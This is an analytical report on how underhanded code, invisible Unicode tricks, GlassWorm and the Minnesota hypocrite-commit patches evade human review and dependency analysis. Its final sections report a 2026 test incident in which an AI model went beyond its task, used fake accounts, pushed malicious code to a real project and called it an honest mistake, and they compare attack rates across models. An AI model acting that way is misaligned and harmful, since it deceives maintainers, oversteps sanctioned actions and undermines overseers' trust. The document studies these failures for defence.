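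Later entries exploited other weaknesses. Solidity (2020) describes one that relied on a compiler bug, since fixed, though the judges thought the code would look suspicious. Another used a contract whose code can be replaced after an audit. The judges pointed out that the audit is worthless unless somebody also checks every later upgrade. The winning entry in 2022 used a little-known quirk of Solidity. ChainSecurity, the winner's employer, discusses the quirk as an example of behaviour that a language's rules leave undefined.

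None of these contests measured how often underhanded code gets past a reviewer. The judges knew that every program was supposed to be malicious, while an ordinary reviewer wouldn't know this, and they were marking entries for cleverness. A high score means the judges admired how well the author had hidden a fault they were looking for.

### Wheeler's test of 40 entries

David Wheeler of the Institute for Defense Analyses, an American research organisation, wanted to know whether simple precautions would catch such code. He took 40 entries from the Obfuscated V Contest, including two of his own, and found the lines responsible for each miscount. The same kinds of fault kept appearing, and the table lists the most common, with the precaution Wheeler chose for each. One entry had two of these faults.

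| Fault | Entries | Precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Misused macros (shorthand that C replaces with other text before compiling) | 9 | Allow macros only where nothing else works, and have several people check them |
| Letters that look like digits | 7 | Forbid names that are easy to confuse with numbers |
| Reading or writing outside the memory set aside for a value | 5 | Run the program with a memory checker |
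| Live code that looks like a comment | 2 | Colour the code and reformat its comments |
| Assignment in place of comparison | 2 | Turn on the compiler's warnings |

At least one of the five precautions caught 30 of the 40 entries. The count would have been 31, but a bug in the compiler GCC stopped it from warning about misleading indentation in one program. Wheeler thought six of the remaining nine would look suspicious to a reviewer because of odd constructs or a strange amount of repetition. The other three were neither caught nor suspicious. One failed to set up a whole table of values, one converted a value to the wrong type, and one checked the same condition twice instead of checking two different ones.

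The best way to hide a fault from a person doesn't seem to be the best way to hide it from a compiler. Eight entries scored at least 6 out of 10 from the judges, and the precautions caught seven of them. The eighth was one of those that Wheeler considered suspicious. The three that escaped scored between 3.7 and 5.3. These scores are only a rough measure of how well an entry fooled people, because they also covered creativity and how plausible the final count looked.

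The result of 30 out of 40 is encouraging, but it probably overstates how well these precautions would work against a new attacker. Wheeler acknowledges that he chose them after studying the entries. He ran the compiler on every program but judged the other four precautions by reasoning about their effects. He also didn't measure how many false alarms they would raise in honest code. The compiler gave many correct warnings about other mistakes in the entries. Wheeler rightly didn't count these, because a programmer could fix those mistakes and leave the miscount in place.

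The contestants also had little reason to avoid compiler warnings, since people were judging their work. An author who expects a team to use these warnings can turn them on before submitting the code and rewrite any code that triggers one. Wheeler suggests keeping the details of some precautions secret for this reason.

### Explanations that missed the fault

Horn had published a one-line explanation of each entry. While looking for the harmful lines, Wheeler found that four of these explanations were wrong or misleading, or described an attack that wasn't in the published code. He concluded that malicious code can be hard to find even for someone who knows it is there and has a hint.

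Only one of the four explanations clearly attributed the miscount to the wrong fault. According to that explanation, the program confused the letter O with a zero. The program does contain that mistake, but the miscount comes mainly from a faulty calculation in other lines, so a reviewer who corrected only the zero would have approved a program that still miscounted votes. The other three cases are less serious: one explanation used an ambiguous word, another mentioned a compiler option without recording what it was, and in the third case the published program contained no attack, so Wheeler left it out of the 40.

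Practice may help reviewers. Wheeler found the attacks easier to spot as he went on, and he suggests training reviewers on examples like these. But the entries were sorted from hardest to easiest, which may explain some of the improvement.

Training in general tricks would not cover everything. Wheeler notes that many winners of a separate contest for underhanded cryptography relied on mathematical weaknesses in their methods, and he thinks specialists need to review such code. Comments can also make a reader less careful. The organiser of a 2015 JavaScript contest admitted to finding it easier to skip code with a good comment above it.

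### Harm that a correct estimate includes

Wheeler's precautions involve looking for suspicious constructs. An impact estimate only lists what a change can affect, so it can be completely accurate for underhanded code and still give no sign that anything is wrong.

Most of the contest entries misbehave inside the function a reviewer would be reading. The highest-scoring Obfuscated V entry, for example, gave a tenth of the votes to one candidate. If someone made such an edit to a vote-counting function with two direct or indirect callers, a tool could correctly list the function and both callers.

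The harmful edit can get through without hiding an edge from the analyzer. If the team accepts changes that affect fewer than, say, five functions, this one qualifies because the analyzer correctly estimates that it affects three. Making the call graph more complete wouldn't help, because nothing is missing from it. The contests suggest that this matters in practice, since skilled people trying to write deceptive code mostly produced this kind.

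This kind may be overrepresented in the contests because their rules favoured it. A short program with one task has few distant functions that a change could affect, and Craver gave extra points for brevity. An attacker working in a program with thousands of files would have more of them to choose from.

Entries that use memory errors are a partial exception. C lets a program write past the end of the space set aside for one value, which may change an unrelated value stored next to it. In one of the 2015 runners-up, a log message of a particular length slightly altered a number that the comparison used. The function that does the arithmetic doesn't call the logging code or read anything the logging code is meant to write, so a graph that tracks each stored value separately would have no arrow between them. The missing arrow would matter little here, because the main comparison function, which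 gives the wrong answer, calls both, and a backward walk from the logging code would still reach it.

Another runner-up made the program run part of an error message as machine code. A call graph has no function to show as the target of that jump. The judges enjoyed the entry but found it complicated and ultimately suspicious.

### Headers and compiler options

A few entries act through files or settings outside the function that misbehaves. In Åkesson's program, the comparison function is ordinary code, but it misbehaves because of a definition in a header that its own file never includes. If a later change added that definition, an analyzer that traced dependencies only backwards from the header would find the code that uses the header, and then that code's callers. It would miss the comparison function, which that code calls and which now receives its numbers in a different form. An analyzer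 that also followed calls forwards would find the function, as would a build-target graph if both files belonged to the same target.

One Obfuscated V entry goes further by leaving the source code correct and putting the deception in the compile command. Contestants submitted the command for compiling their programs, and Horn used it to give a standard function's name another meaning. The source contains a call to that function that the compiled program doesn't make, so a call graph drawn from the source alone would describe a different program from the one that counts the votes. Horn no longer had the original command when Wheeler asked, so supplied a new one with the same effect. Wheeler considered it extremely obvious to anyone who read it, but a reviewer shown only the source could not notice it.

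Another entry included a script that rewrote the program before compiling it, a technique similar to the XZ attack but cruder. The script was so hard to read that Wheeler expected a reviewer to reject it on sight.

An analyzer can avoid both problems by working from the same build commands as the compiler, or from the compiled program. Changes to the build commands also need separate review. Wheeler recommends carefully reviewing any compiler option that does more than turn on warnings, because such options can change what the source code means.

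### When the display differs from the program

In those two entries, the analyzer may have the wrong program because it doesn't receive everything the compiler does. A person can also read the wrong program while the analyzer has the right one, as *Trojan Source* (Boucher and Anderson, 2021) demonstrated with ordinary text characters.

Unicode, the standard computers use to store most text, includes invisible characters that control the order in which a line's characters are displayed, because English runs from left to right and Arabic from right to left. An editor applies these controls, but a compiler generally reads the characters in stored order. An attacker can use the difference to make a line display as one valid piece of code and compile as another.

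These control characters normally cause an error in the middle of code, but most languages allow them in comments and strings. The researchers describe three effects. A function may stop early because an instruction that looks like part of a comment actually runs. A security check may be missing because what looks like code is really a comment. Two strings that look identical may also fail to match. The researchers produced working examples in 12 languages, including C, Java, JavaScript and Python.

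A related attack uses characters from different alphabets that look the same, such as the Latin H and the Cyrillic Н. A program can contain two functions whose names look identical to a reader, and call the harmful one.

Neither attack misleads an analyzer that follows the language's own rules or works from compiled code. If a displayed check is actually part of a comment, the call graph contains no call from it. If two function names differ by one Cyrillic letter, the graph has two separate functions. An impact estimate may therefore be more accurate than the reviewer's understanding of the change, although the reviewer couldn't tell from a list of affected functions that the displayed code was misleading.

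In October 2021, Boucher and Anderson tested code editors and the websites GitHub, GitLab and Bitbucket. All three sites displayed the deceptive version in Chrome, Firefox and Edge, as did the editor Visual Studio Code. Vim revealed the control characters on Mac and Linux. Syntax colouring sometimes looked odd near the hidden characters, but the researchers expected most developers not to notice. Wheeler missed this clue when he opened a Python program in an editor with syntax colouring, even though he knew the program was deceptive.

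Language models receive text as characters, not as an image, so they may be able to detect hidden characters. But *Reverse CAPTCHA* (2026) found in tests of five models that language models can also act on instructions written in invisible characters. This is a good reason for Vercel to remove such characters before its classifier reads a change.

### How toolmakers responded

Boucher and Anderson began warning toolmakers on 25 July 2021 and gave them 99 days to prepare before publication. They contacted 19 companies and organisations, and nine committed to a fix. Some closed the report quickly because it didn't resemble a known kind of security flaw. The responses that the researchers describe were quite different from one another:

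| Tool | Response |
|---|---|
| GitHub | Shows a warning and makes the control characters visible |
| Bitbucket | Makes the control characters visible |
| GitLab and Visual Studio Code | Make control characters and possible look-alike letters visible |
| Emacs (editor) | Highlights suspected malicious uses |
| Rust compiler | Stops with an error |
| GCC (compiler for C and other languages) | Warns by default |
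| LLVM (compiler project) | Added a check to a separate tool, to avoid slowing the compiler |
| Java | Made no change, because its developers consider this a problem for editors |

The Java team's position makes some sense, since the compiler follows the stored text exactly. Boucher and Anderson prefer protection in compilers because it covers everyone who builds the program, whatever editor they use. For a team that reviews code on GitHub, GitHub's warning probably matters more, because it appears while a reviewer is deciding whether to accept the change. A change that skips human review needs an automatic check, because nobody will read a warning.

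Such a check should cause little trouble. GitHub searched more than a billion changes made public between January and mid-October 2021 for unclosed control characters in comments or text. It found them in 7,444 changes, or fewer than one in 100,000. About 98.8% of the results were harmless, and many probably came from tools that inserted the characters incorrectly. The other 1.2% used similar techniques, though not always maliciously. They included deliberately hard-to-read code, a test example for a security tool, and experiments by two recipients of the researchers' confidential warning.

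Rust's developers searched every package ever submitted to their public registry and found no attacks. These searches suggest that attackers rarely used the method before 2021, although the GitHub search covered only one pattern of control characters and would have missed look-alike letters.

Experienced developers caught a 2003 attempt to backdoor Linux when they noticed the faulty line. Boucher and Anderson point out that hidden characters could have made the attempt harder to detect, because the line might have looked correct on the screen.

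### GlassWorm

In October 2025, the security company Koi discovered GlassWorm, malware that spread through extensions, or add-ons, for the Visual Studio Code editor. On 17 October, it compromised seven extensions with more than 10,700 downloads on Open VSX, a public marketplace, according to iTnews' *Hidden "Glassworm" malware spreads through infected VS Code extensions*. Endor Labs' *How GlassWorm Exploited Unicode Shadows in VS Code Supply Chains* gives a total of more than 35,000 downloads for the campaign.

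GlassWorm stole passwords and cryptocurrency and gave its operators remote access to developers' computers. Heise online's *Dangerous and invisible worm found in Visual Studio Code extensions* reports that the worm also affected Microsoft's marketplace.

Trojan Source changes the apparent order of visible text, whereas part of GlassWorm's malicious code consisted of invisible Unicode characters. Visual Studio Code had been revealing direction controls and look-alike letters since Trojan Source was disclosed, but Endor Labs found that GlassWorm's characters still did not show in editors. A defence that lists particular characters protects only against those characters. Allowing only a short list of approved characters would be stricter, and Wheeler recommended this in 2020, before either attack was public.

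GlassWorm may also have been harder for analyzers than Trojan Source. Koi reported that both developers and security tools missed the hidden code. Invisible characters in text are only data until a program turns them into instructions. A call graph built before then wouldn't contain the calls those instructions make, much as it can miss calls inside `eval`. Both the reader and the analyzer would then be working from an incomplete program.

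Koi's tool flagged one of the extensions, CodeJoy, because it behaved abnormally. The XZ backdoor was also discovered through its effects on a running system. These cases show that running a program can reveal hidden code when reading the source has failed. Two famous cases don't prove that it's the best method, since attacks that behave normally are less likely to become famous.

The attackers published whole extensions, which developers usually install without reading the source, so the episode is better evidence about marketplaces and scanners than about a reviewer who reads each change. Techzine reports that Open VSX responded by adding a security scan at publication.

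ThaiCERT's *GlassWorm Returns with Over 24 Malicious Extensions Targeting Developers* describes how the campaign later returned with more than 24 extensions that imitated popular developer tools. GlassWorm also uses the passwords it steals from developers to compromise more packages and extensions. An infected update can therefore come from a developer's account with a long, honest record, and a review rule based on the author's history would treat it as trustworthy.

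## What did the hypocrite-commit study show about small patches?

In August 2020, researchers at the University of Minnesota tried deceptive code on the maintainers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. The maintainers review *patches* (proposed changes) that anyone may send by email, and unlike the contest judges, they didn't know to expect deception. The researchers used false names and sent small patches that appeared to fix bugs but were meant to introduce security flaws. They called these patches "hypocrite commits".

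Wu and Lu concluded in *On the Feasibility of Stealthily Introducing Vulnerabilities in Open-Source Software* that such an attack on the Linux kernel is practical. In May 2021, the Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board reported that the kernel's reviewers had stopped every flawed patch. By then Wu and Lu had withdrawn the paper because they had experimented on the maintainers without consent.

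### A flaw that is already partly there

A security flaw often needs several conditions, which may be in different parts of a program. A program with all but one of them is still safe, but a short patch that adds the last one creates the flaw. Wu and Lu call the incomplete version an *immature vulnerability*. Their tools found more than 6,000 places in the kernel where a patch might complete a use-after-free flaw, in which a program uses memory after freeing it.

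An honest programmer could make the same kind of mistake in the online shop. Suppose the function `ship_order` charges the customer and books a courier. If the booking fails, the function reports the failure but doesn't refund the customer. A programmer notices this and adds one line that issues the refund, which looks like a sensible fix to someone who reads only that line. However, the checkout function that calls `ship_order` already issues a refund whenever it receives a failure report, so the customer is now refunded twice.

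Wu and Lu describe a real kernel patch that added one line, which seemed to prevent a memory leak. Code elsewhere already did the same job, and the resulting flaw lasted five years. Of the kernel vulnerabilities whose origins were known, they traced 138 (9.8%) to patches that changed fewer than 30 lines and added no features. The contributors had not intended any harm.

Small patches can be dangerous, but these figures don't show that they are more dangerous than large ones. Earlier research cited by Wu and Lu found that more than 70% of bug fixes change fewer than 30 lines, so small patches probably make up well over 9.8% of all kernel changes. If so, a small patch is less likely than the average change to introduce a vulnerability. Meta's older risk model counted changed lines, which is reasonable for predicting honest mistakes.

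### What happened to the patches

Wu and Lu (2020), in *Clarifications on the “hypocrite commit” work (FAQ)*, describe three incorrect patches that each changed fewer than five lines. They waited until a maintainer replied that a patch looked good, then immediately pointed out the flaw and supplied a correct fix. They say the maintainers agreed in all three cases not to proceed, and that none of the incorrect patches entered any version of the kernel.

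The Board counted five messages. *Trust and the Linux kernel*, a presentation by senior kernel developer Kroah-Hartman (2025), gives the outcome of each. The dates come from the Board's timeline, which Machek (2021) quoted on the kernel mailing list.

| Sent in August 2020 | What the researchers intended | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 4 August | A genuine fix | Maintainers ignored it because the author's name, "James Bond", was invalid |
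| 9 August | A planted flaw | The maintainer rejected it at once |
| 20 August | A planted flaw, but the patch was actually valid | Maintainers accepted it, then removed it later because of the false name |
| 20 August | A planted flaw | The maintainer saw that it was wrong and suggested solutions, but got no reply |
| 21 August | A planted flaw | The maintainer saw that it was wrong and suggested solutions, and the sender apologised |

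The first patch was not part of the experiment. The researchers had sent it from the wrong account by mistake, according to a report by the news site LWN quoted in destinyland's *Linux Stops Reverting Most University of Minnesota Patches, Admits Good Faith*. Three of the four experimental patches were flawed.

The two sides disagree about whether reviewers missed anything. Wu and Lu's procedure implies that maintainers approved flawed patches before the researchers stepped in. Kroah-Hartman mentions no such approval and says the paper ignored the maintainers' success. The Board found that developers had "caught, or ignored" every invalid submission, as quoted in TechRadar's *Linux review board says rogue researchers did not successfully insert buggy patches*.

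LWN also reported that maintainers accepted none of the three flawed patches, but that the planted flaw was not always the reason. A maintainer who rejects a patch over another mistake keeps the flaw out without finding it. This gives some support to Wu and Lu's view that such flaws are hard to see, but not to the claim that they had shown a working attack.

In a comment below Corbet's *Looking back at the UMN episode* (2021), a reviewer using the name error27 disputes that one of the planted flaws was a flaw. The reviewer recalls being blamed for missing a use of released memory. The reviewer had explained that other code still held on to that memory, so the program could use it safely, but the researchers did not accept this.

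Even the researchers couldn't reliably tell which of their patches were harmful. Kroah-Hartman says that the accepted patch was valid because its author had misunderstood the code, but that the paper described it as invalid. The University of Minnesota's *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021) agrees that one of the four patches was valid, but says that none of the four got past review. This conflicts with Kroah-Hartman's account that the valid patch was accepted.

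### The review of the university's earlier patches

The dispute escalated in April 2021, when another Minnesota researcher sent the kernel some poor patches based on a new analysis tool. Kroah-Hartman thought the experiment was continuing and told maintainers to reject the university's contributions by default. *Intentionally buggy commits for fame—and papers* (Edge, 2021) reported that Kroah-Hartman also prepared to undo 190 earlier changes and listed 68 more for manual review. One maintainer, Guenter Roeck, said the affair had made small fixes from strangers less welcome.

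The suspicion turned out to be wrong, and the Board accepted that the April patches were sent in good faith. But kernel developers still had to check the university's earlier work, and 95 of them helped to review 435 changes. Tom's Hardware's *Linux Foundation Issues Frosty Final Judgment in UMN Scandal* gives the results:

| Result | Changes |
|---|---|
| Correct | 349 |
| Incorrect and still in need of a fix | 39 |
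| Incorrect but already fixed | 25 |
| No longer relevant | 12 |
| Made before the research group existed | 9 |
| Removed at the author's request | 1 |

Kroah-Hartman says about 20% of the changes were incorrect. That figure seems to include every change outside the first row, even those that nobody had found to be wrong. The two rows of incorrect changes add up to 64, or about 15%.

These 64 changes are better evidence about the limits of review than the three deliberately flawed patches, because reviewers stopped those three but maintainers had accepted all 64. The mistakes in the 64 were accidental, and the university says that it submitted everything before 9 August 2020 in good faith. Not all of the mistakes were security flaws, though, and most of the changes were to obscure device drivers, which may get less attention than the rest of the kernel.

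### The objection about consent

In *Ethics concerns about paper accepted for publication* (December 2020), Linderud, Torres-Arias and two other security researchers objected to the paper. They argued that Wu and Lu had experimented on developers with no sign of ethical approval. They also warned that automated systems that copy kernel changes into other versions might copy a flawed patch but not its later correction.

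Wu and Lu did not consult the university's ethics board beforehand because they believed they were studying a process rather than people. The board later agreed and issued an exemption. In an open letter, to which Kroah-Hartman replied (Greg KH, 2021), the researchers said they had not asked the maintainers for permission because the maintainers would then have watched for the patches.

Reviewers who expect a trick may read more carefully than usual, but the researchers could have asked the kernel's leaders to approve a test without telling individual reviewers when it would happen. René Mayrhofer, one of the four objectors, wrote in a comment below LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021) that research without informed consent is acceptable only in very limited cases, under close independent oversight. Wu and Lu had neither the leaders' approval nor this kind of oversight.

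In their withdrawal letter of 26 April 2021, Wu and Lu (2021) acknowledged that they should have worked with community leaders first. They said they were withdrawing the paper because they did not want to benefit from an improperly conducted study or have others copy its methods. Neither reason concerns whether the findings are correct. The grounds for doubting the experiment come from the Board and the maintainers.

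IEEE S&P, the conference that accepted the paper, had also paid little attention to its ethics. *An IEEE statement on the UMN paper* (Corbet, 2021) reports that the four reviewers placed the paper in the top 5% of submissions and that only one briefly mentioned a possible ethical concern. The conference then announced an ethics review board for the following year. The kernel's guidelines now require developers to opt in before anyone experiments on their behaviour.

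### What follows for impact estimates

A patch's size and the number of functions it affects do not measure its danger when the danger depends on existing code. In the refund example, suppose that only the checkout function calls `ship_order`, and only the checkout page calls the checkout function. An edit to `ship_order` can then affect three functions, and a tool that lists all three is correct. If the checkout function did not already issue refunds, the same added line would be a good fix, and the tool would still list the same three functions.

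This argument doesn't depend on the Minnesota experiment. The study's main contribution is historical evidence that honest programmers have completed flaws in this way, sometimes with very short patches. The figure of 6,000 possible places is weaker evidence because it comes from the researchers' own tools and counts potential rather than confirmed flaws.

Nobody ran an impact tool on the experimental patches, so their estimated reach is unknown. The patches were short, but a five-line edit to a widely used function can affect thousands of other functions. A tool might have estimated a large reach for some of the patches and sent them to a human reviewer.

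The type of flaw also matters. A use-after-free bug, like the memory errors in some contest entries, can affect functions that have no path to the change in the call graph. The estimate of the change's reach may then be too small, as well as a poor guide to severity. In the refund example, the estimate is a poor guide to severity but isn't too small.

The sample of three patches is also far too small to show how often reviewers catch such patches. If reviewers had an independent 50% chance of catching each one, they would still catch all three one time in eight. Wu and Lu calculated that maintainers catch only about 19% of the memory flaws introduced by one difficult kind of patch. That figure doesn't necessarily conflict with the Board's finding that all three patches were caught, since the two measure different things.

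The university has said how many patches the researchers sent, so the record of the experiment includes attempts that failed as well as any that might have succeeded. This is an advantage over studying real attacks such as the XZ backdoor, because nobody knows how many of those remain undiscovered.

All the reviewers in the experiment were human, so the results don't show how an AI reviewer would have done. It would at least need access to the relevant code. For example, a maintainer who knows the program might remember that the checkout function already issues refunds, but an AI reviewer could not tell this from the inputs that Vercel's classifier gets.

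Human reviewers rejected the three flawed patches, which would have skipped review under a rule exempting patches of fewer than five lines. The kernel had no such rule, and Kroah-Hartman concluded that its development model works, but he added, "We got lucky". At a September 2021 maintainers' meeting, Ted Ts'o said that the Minnesota researchers "weren't smart" about how they tried to add bugs and asked what would happen with more capable attackers. Corbet reports that Ts'o thought the only solution was better tools for detecting security problems. *Not In My Git Yard* (Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli, 2026) still credits luck and manual review for the failure of known attempts to plant backdoors in widely used open-source projects.

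## Does a small impact estimate say anything about a change from a hostile agent?

In July 2026 an AI model tried much the same thing as the Minnesota researchers, without being asked. During a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 sent malicious code to a real open-source project, then used fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) says the attempt caused no real-world harm.

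### The July 2026 incident

UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes a test of how well models can attack computer networks. Each agent had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, and AISI ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. The agents had access to the open internet, and AISI had switched off the developers' filters against dangerous activity, a configuration the public doesn't get.

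Some of the instructions mistakenly prohibited the intended solution. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that in 7 of the 10 Mythos 5 runs with this mistake, the model tried to attack by the forbidden route. Some agents went beyond the task even when they had what they needed to solve it properly, so the mistake doesn't explain all of the behavior.

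AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5's actions occurred in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five.

In the most serious run, Mythos 5 first tried permitted methods and failed. It then concluded that the target network got software from GitHub and chose a repository whose developer had nothing to do with the test. After it submitted the malicious code, an outside developer warned of a problem. Mythos 5 called it an honest mistake, appeared to correct it, and tried to add the malicious code again, according to XenoSpectrum. The maintainer never accepted the change. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) quotes Anthropic calling the behaviour "a severe form of dishonesty".

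Mythos 5 doesn't seem to have wanted to hurt anyone. AISI thinks it was trying to finish its task and that deception was a by-product. A follow-up investigation, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), describes a kind of motivated reasoning in which the model found bad arguments for carrying on. For example, the repository contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, and Mythos 5 often inferred from it that the maintainer was an AI and part of the exercise. A human developer who uses such assistants would have the same file.

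The author's motive makes little difference to a team that receives the change, so "hostile" below means only that the author is trying to get a harmful change accepted. Mythos 5 could answer its reviewers and try again, but the untrusted agent considered here controls only the content of the change.

### How other models behaved

Järviniemi and colleagues replayed the incident from the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit its code. They had the model resume from a summary of its earlier work, to which they added evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. A simulator produced the results of its actions, so nothing reached the internet. Even with 16 such additions, Mythos 5 went ahead in every sample, although it usually said, when asked separately, that doing so would harm a real person. When the summary also contained a section telling it not to attack, it still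 attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

The researchers then wrote another 100 simulated scenarios, each with a cybersecurity task and an outsider the model might attack. The table gives the share of runs in which each model tried to deliver malicious code to the outsider.

| Model | Developer | Tried to deliver malicious code |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% |
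| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% |

Anthropic's models improved a great deal after Mythos 5, while OpenAI's got worse. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) had already reported that GPT-6 Astra attacked more often than its two predecessors. Its attack rate is hard to interpret, though, because in 89% of runs it wrote in its reasoning that the results of its actions were made up. It might behave differently if it believed they were real.

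The low figures also need care, because Mythos 5.1 almost never attacked in the new scenarios but often did in the replays. The replays began with an attack already under way, and both Mythos 5.1 and GPT-5.5 often continued it. Of the models in the replays, only Opus 5.5 produced no attacks at all.

Anthropic and AISI disagree about why the newer Claude models did better. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggests that better training may have helped, while AISI can't rule out that the models recognised a test of their behaviour. Mythos 5 considered that possibility in only 2% of runs, and the later models did so much more often. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that Anthropic's own audits show the same trend. Awareness of being tested affected what Mythos 5.2 did in 43% of audit transcripts, compared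 with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. The post criticises Anthropic for saying little about how much this changes the model's behaviour. The criticism is fair, because without that information nobody can tell how far to trust a low rate of attacks.

None of these experiments involved a dependency analyzer. Järviniemi and colleagues recorded whether a model tried to deliver malicious code, but didn't measure how much of the target program the code could affect or what a tool would have estimated. The research on call graphs used code by honest programmers, and the underhanded-code contests had human entrants and judges. None of this work tests whether an AI agent can hide a change's reach from dependency analysis, so the answer has to come from reasoning about what a team could infer from a small estimate.

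### What a pass does to the odds

Suppose a team has a tool that flags some changes for human review and passes the rest. How much a pass should reassure the team depends on how often harmful changes pass compared with harmless ones:

odds of harm after a pass = odds before × P(pass | harmful) / P(pass | harmless)

Here P(pass | harmful) means the share of harmful changes that pass. The fraction is called a *likelihood ratio*. If the ratio is below 1, a pass is evidence of safety, and the evidence is stronger when the ratio is lower. If the ratio is 1, the team learns nothing from a pass, because harmful and harmless changes pass equally often.

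Adams and colleagues give an example of a threshold for Meta's Diff Risk Score, which predicts production incidents. It flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. The score doesn't measure reach, but the arithmetic is the same for any tool that passes some changes and flags others. If two changes in a thousand cause an incident, as Liu and colleagues report for Meta, then 100,000 changes divide up like this:

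| | Cause an incident | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 120 | 9,880 | 10,000 |
| Passed | 80 | 89,920 | 90,000 |
| All | 200 | 99,800 | 100,000 |

The likelihood ratio for a pass is about 0.4/0.9, or 0.44. (The 0.9 is the share of all changes that pass, but incidents are so rare that the share of harmless changes that pass is practically the same.) A pass therefore lowers the odds of an incident from 1:499 to 1:1,124. That is useful, but perhaps a smaller drop than one would expect from a tool that catches most harmful changes, because 80 of the 200 still get through.

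The example is more optimistic than Meta's published test from 2024. In that test, the best language model put 42.3% of the incident-causing changes in the riskiest tenth, which would give a ratio of 0.577/0.9, or 0.64. A laxer rule can give a better or worse ratio, depending on where the harmful changes are in the ranking, so a team needs to calculate the ratio for its own threshold.

These figures all come from changes whose authors, as far as anyone knows, weren't trying to influence the score. Suppose an author could make every harmful change pass, while the tool still flagged 10% of harmless changes. The ratio would then be 1/0.9, or 1.11. A pass would be very slight evidence of harm, because only harmless changes would ever fail.

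This second case is an assumed limit. Nobody has measured how often a hostile agent's changes would pass Meta's score or any impact estimate, and the true share could be far below 100%. A clumsy attacker's changes might even pass less often than an honest programmer's, if malicious code tends to look odd or touch sensitive files. The next table shows the ratio for several possible shares, again assuming that 90% of harmless changes pass.

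| Share of harmful changes that pass | Likelihood ratio for a pass |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.11 |
| 40% (Meta's example) | 0.44 |
| 70% | 0.78 |
| 90% | 1.00 |
| 100% (assumed limit) | 1.11 |

If 90% of harmless changes pass, a pass is worthless as evidence once 90% of harmful changes pass too. A hostile agent only needs its harmful changes to be flagged about as rarely as harmless ones, which is much easier than hiding every one. An agent that writes ordinary-looking code might manage this without considering the tool.

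Making the threshold stricter doesn't help in the assumed limit, where every harmful change can get a passing score. By default, an employee's change at Meta must have a score in the safest 5% to qualify for RADAR. If every harmful change could get such a score but only 5% of harmless ones did, the ratio of their pass rates would be 1/0.05, or 20. As many harmful changes would pass as before, but among far fewer harmless ones. In practice, a stricter threshold is presumably harder to meet, so it might well reduce the number of harmful changes that pass.

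Nobody has published the equivalent figures for a rule based on reach. A team would need to know what share of its harmful changes and what share of its harmless changes had small estimates. The ratio for honest mistakes could be better or worse than 0.44. Widely used code can break more things, but teams may also test it more thoroughly.

### Why a good overall record doesn't settle it

A real team has both kinds of author. If we add five acts of sabotage to the 100,000 changes above and all five pass, the team has 205 harmful changes, or 2.05 per thousand. Among the roughly 90,000 changes that pass, 85 are harmful, or about 0.94 per thousand, so by this measure the tool has more than halved the danger.

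All of that improvement comes from accidents. The tool has caught 120 of them but none of the five sabotaged changes, so sabotage rises from 2.4% of all harmful changes to 5.9% of those that pass. A manager who looked only at the combined rate would see a success, but the tool succeeded only against accidents. If the sabotage never caused a visible incident, the manager's data wouldn't include those five changes.

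The likelihood ratio therefore depends on who wrote the change. A team that measures a ratio of 0.44 across all its authors can't apply it to an agent that may be hostile. The same is true of a call graph's average recall on ordinary programs. Both averages come from code whose authors had no reason to influence the result.

### Large and small estimates

In Meta's example, a flag is stronger evidence than a pass, even when authors are honest. The tool flags 60% of the changes that cause incidents and about 10% of the others. A flag therefore multiplies the odds of an incident by about six, while a pass divides them by a little over two.

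The difference grows when the author may be hostile. A large impact estimate does not let a harmful change through, whether or not it is accurate. If the change really can affect hundreds of functions, somebody should read it carefully. If the tool has included calls that can never happen, the team wastes some reading time.

A small estimate can mislead even when the tool works as designed. The call graph may lack an edge, as with the shop's invoice plugin, or the estimate may be complete and the change still harmful, as with the edit that deletes new backups. Either case helps a hostile author, while a large estimate that sends the change to a reviewer does not. The author therefore has a reason to cause only errors that make the estimate too small.

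A small impact estimate doesn't prove that a change is safe, but a large one is a reason for care. If a tool treats every lookup by name as a call to everything, though, nearly all changes get a large estimate, and a large estimate is no more informative than a small one.

It is sensible to read any change with a large impact estimate, whoever wrote it. The assumed limit, that hostile changes always pass, would imply that a flagged change can't be hostile, so a team could worry less about sabotage when the estimate is large. But nobody has tested that assumption, and a flagged change could still do harm by accident. If flagged changes began to get less scrutiny, a hostile author would also no longer have a reason to avoid the flag.

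Adams and colleagues count it as an advantage that Meta's language-model reviewer can approve changes that simpler checks might flag as risky, such as a large but trivial reorganisation of code. That saves time when the model is right. But the model's approval can also cancel another tool's warning, and the model bases that approval on text that the change's author wrote.

A small estimate from a sound analyzer would show that the change's reach was small, even if a hostile agent wrote it, though not that the change was safe. But the analyzers people use in practice aren't fully sound.

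### If hostile changes are rare

One reasonable objection is that almost no AI-written changes are sabotage, and the available evidence mostly supports this. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI lab, and found no confirmed case. The models included Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is much older than Mythos 5. AISI also says there is no clear sign of behaviour like the July incident outside testing.

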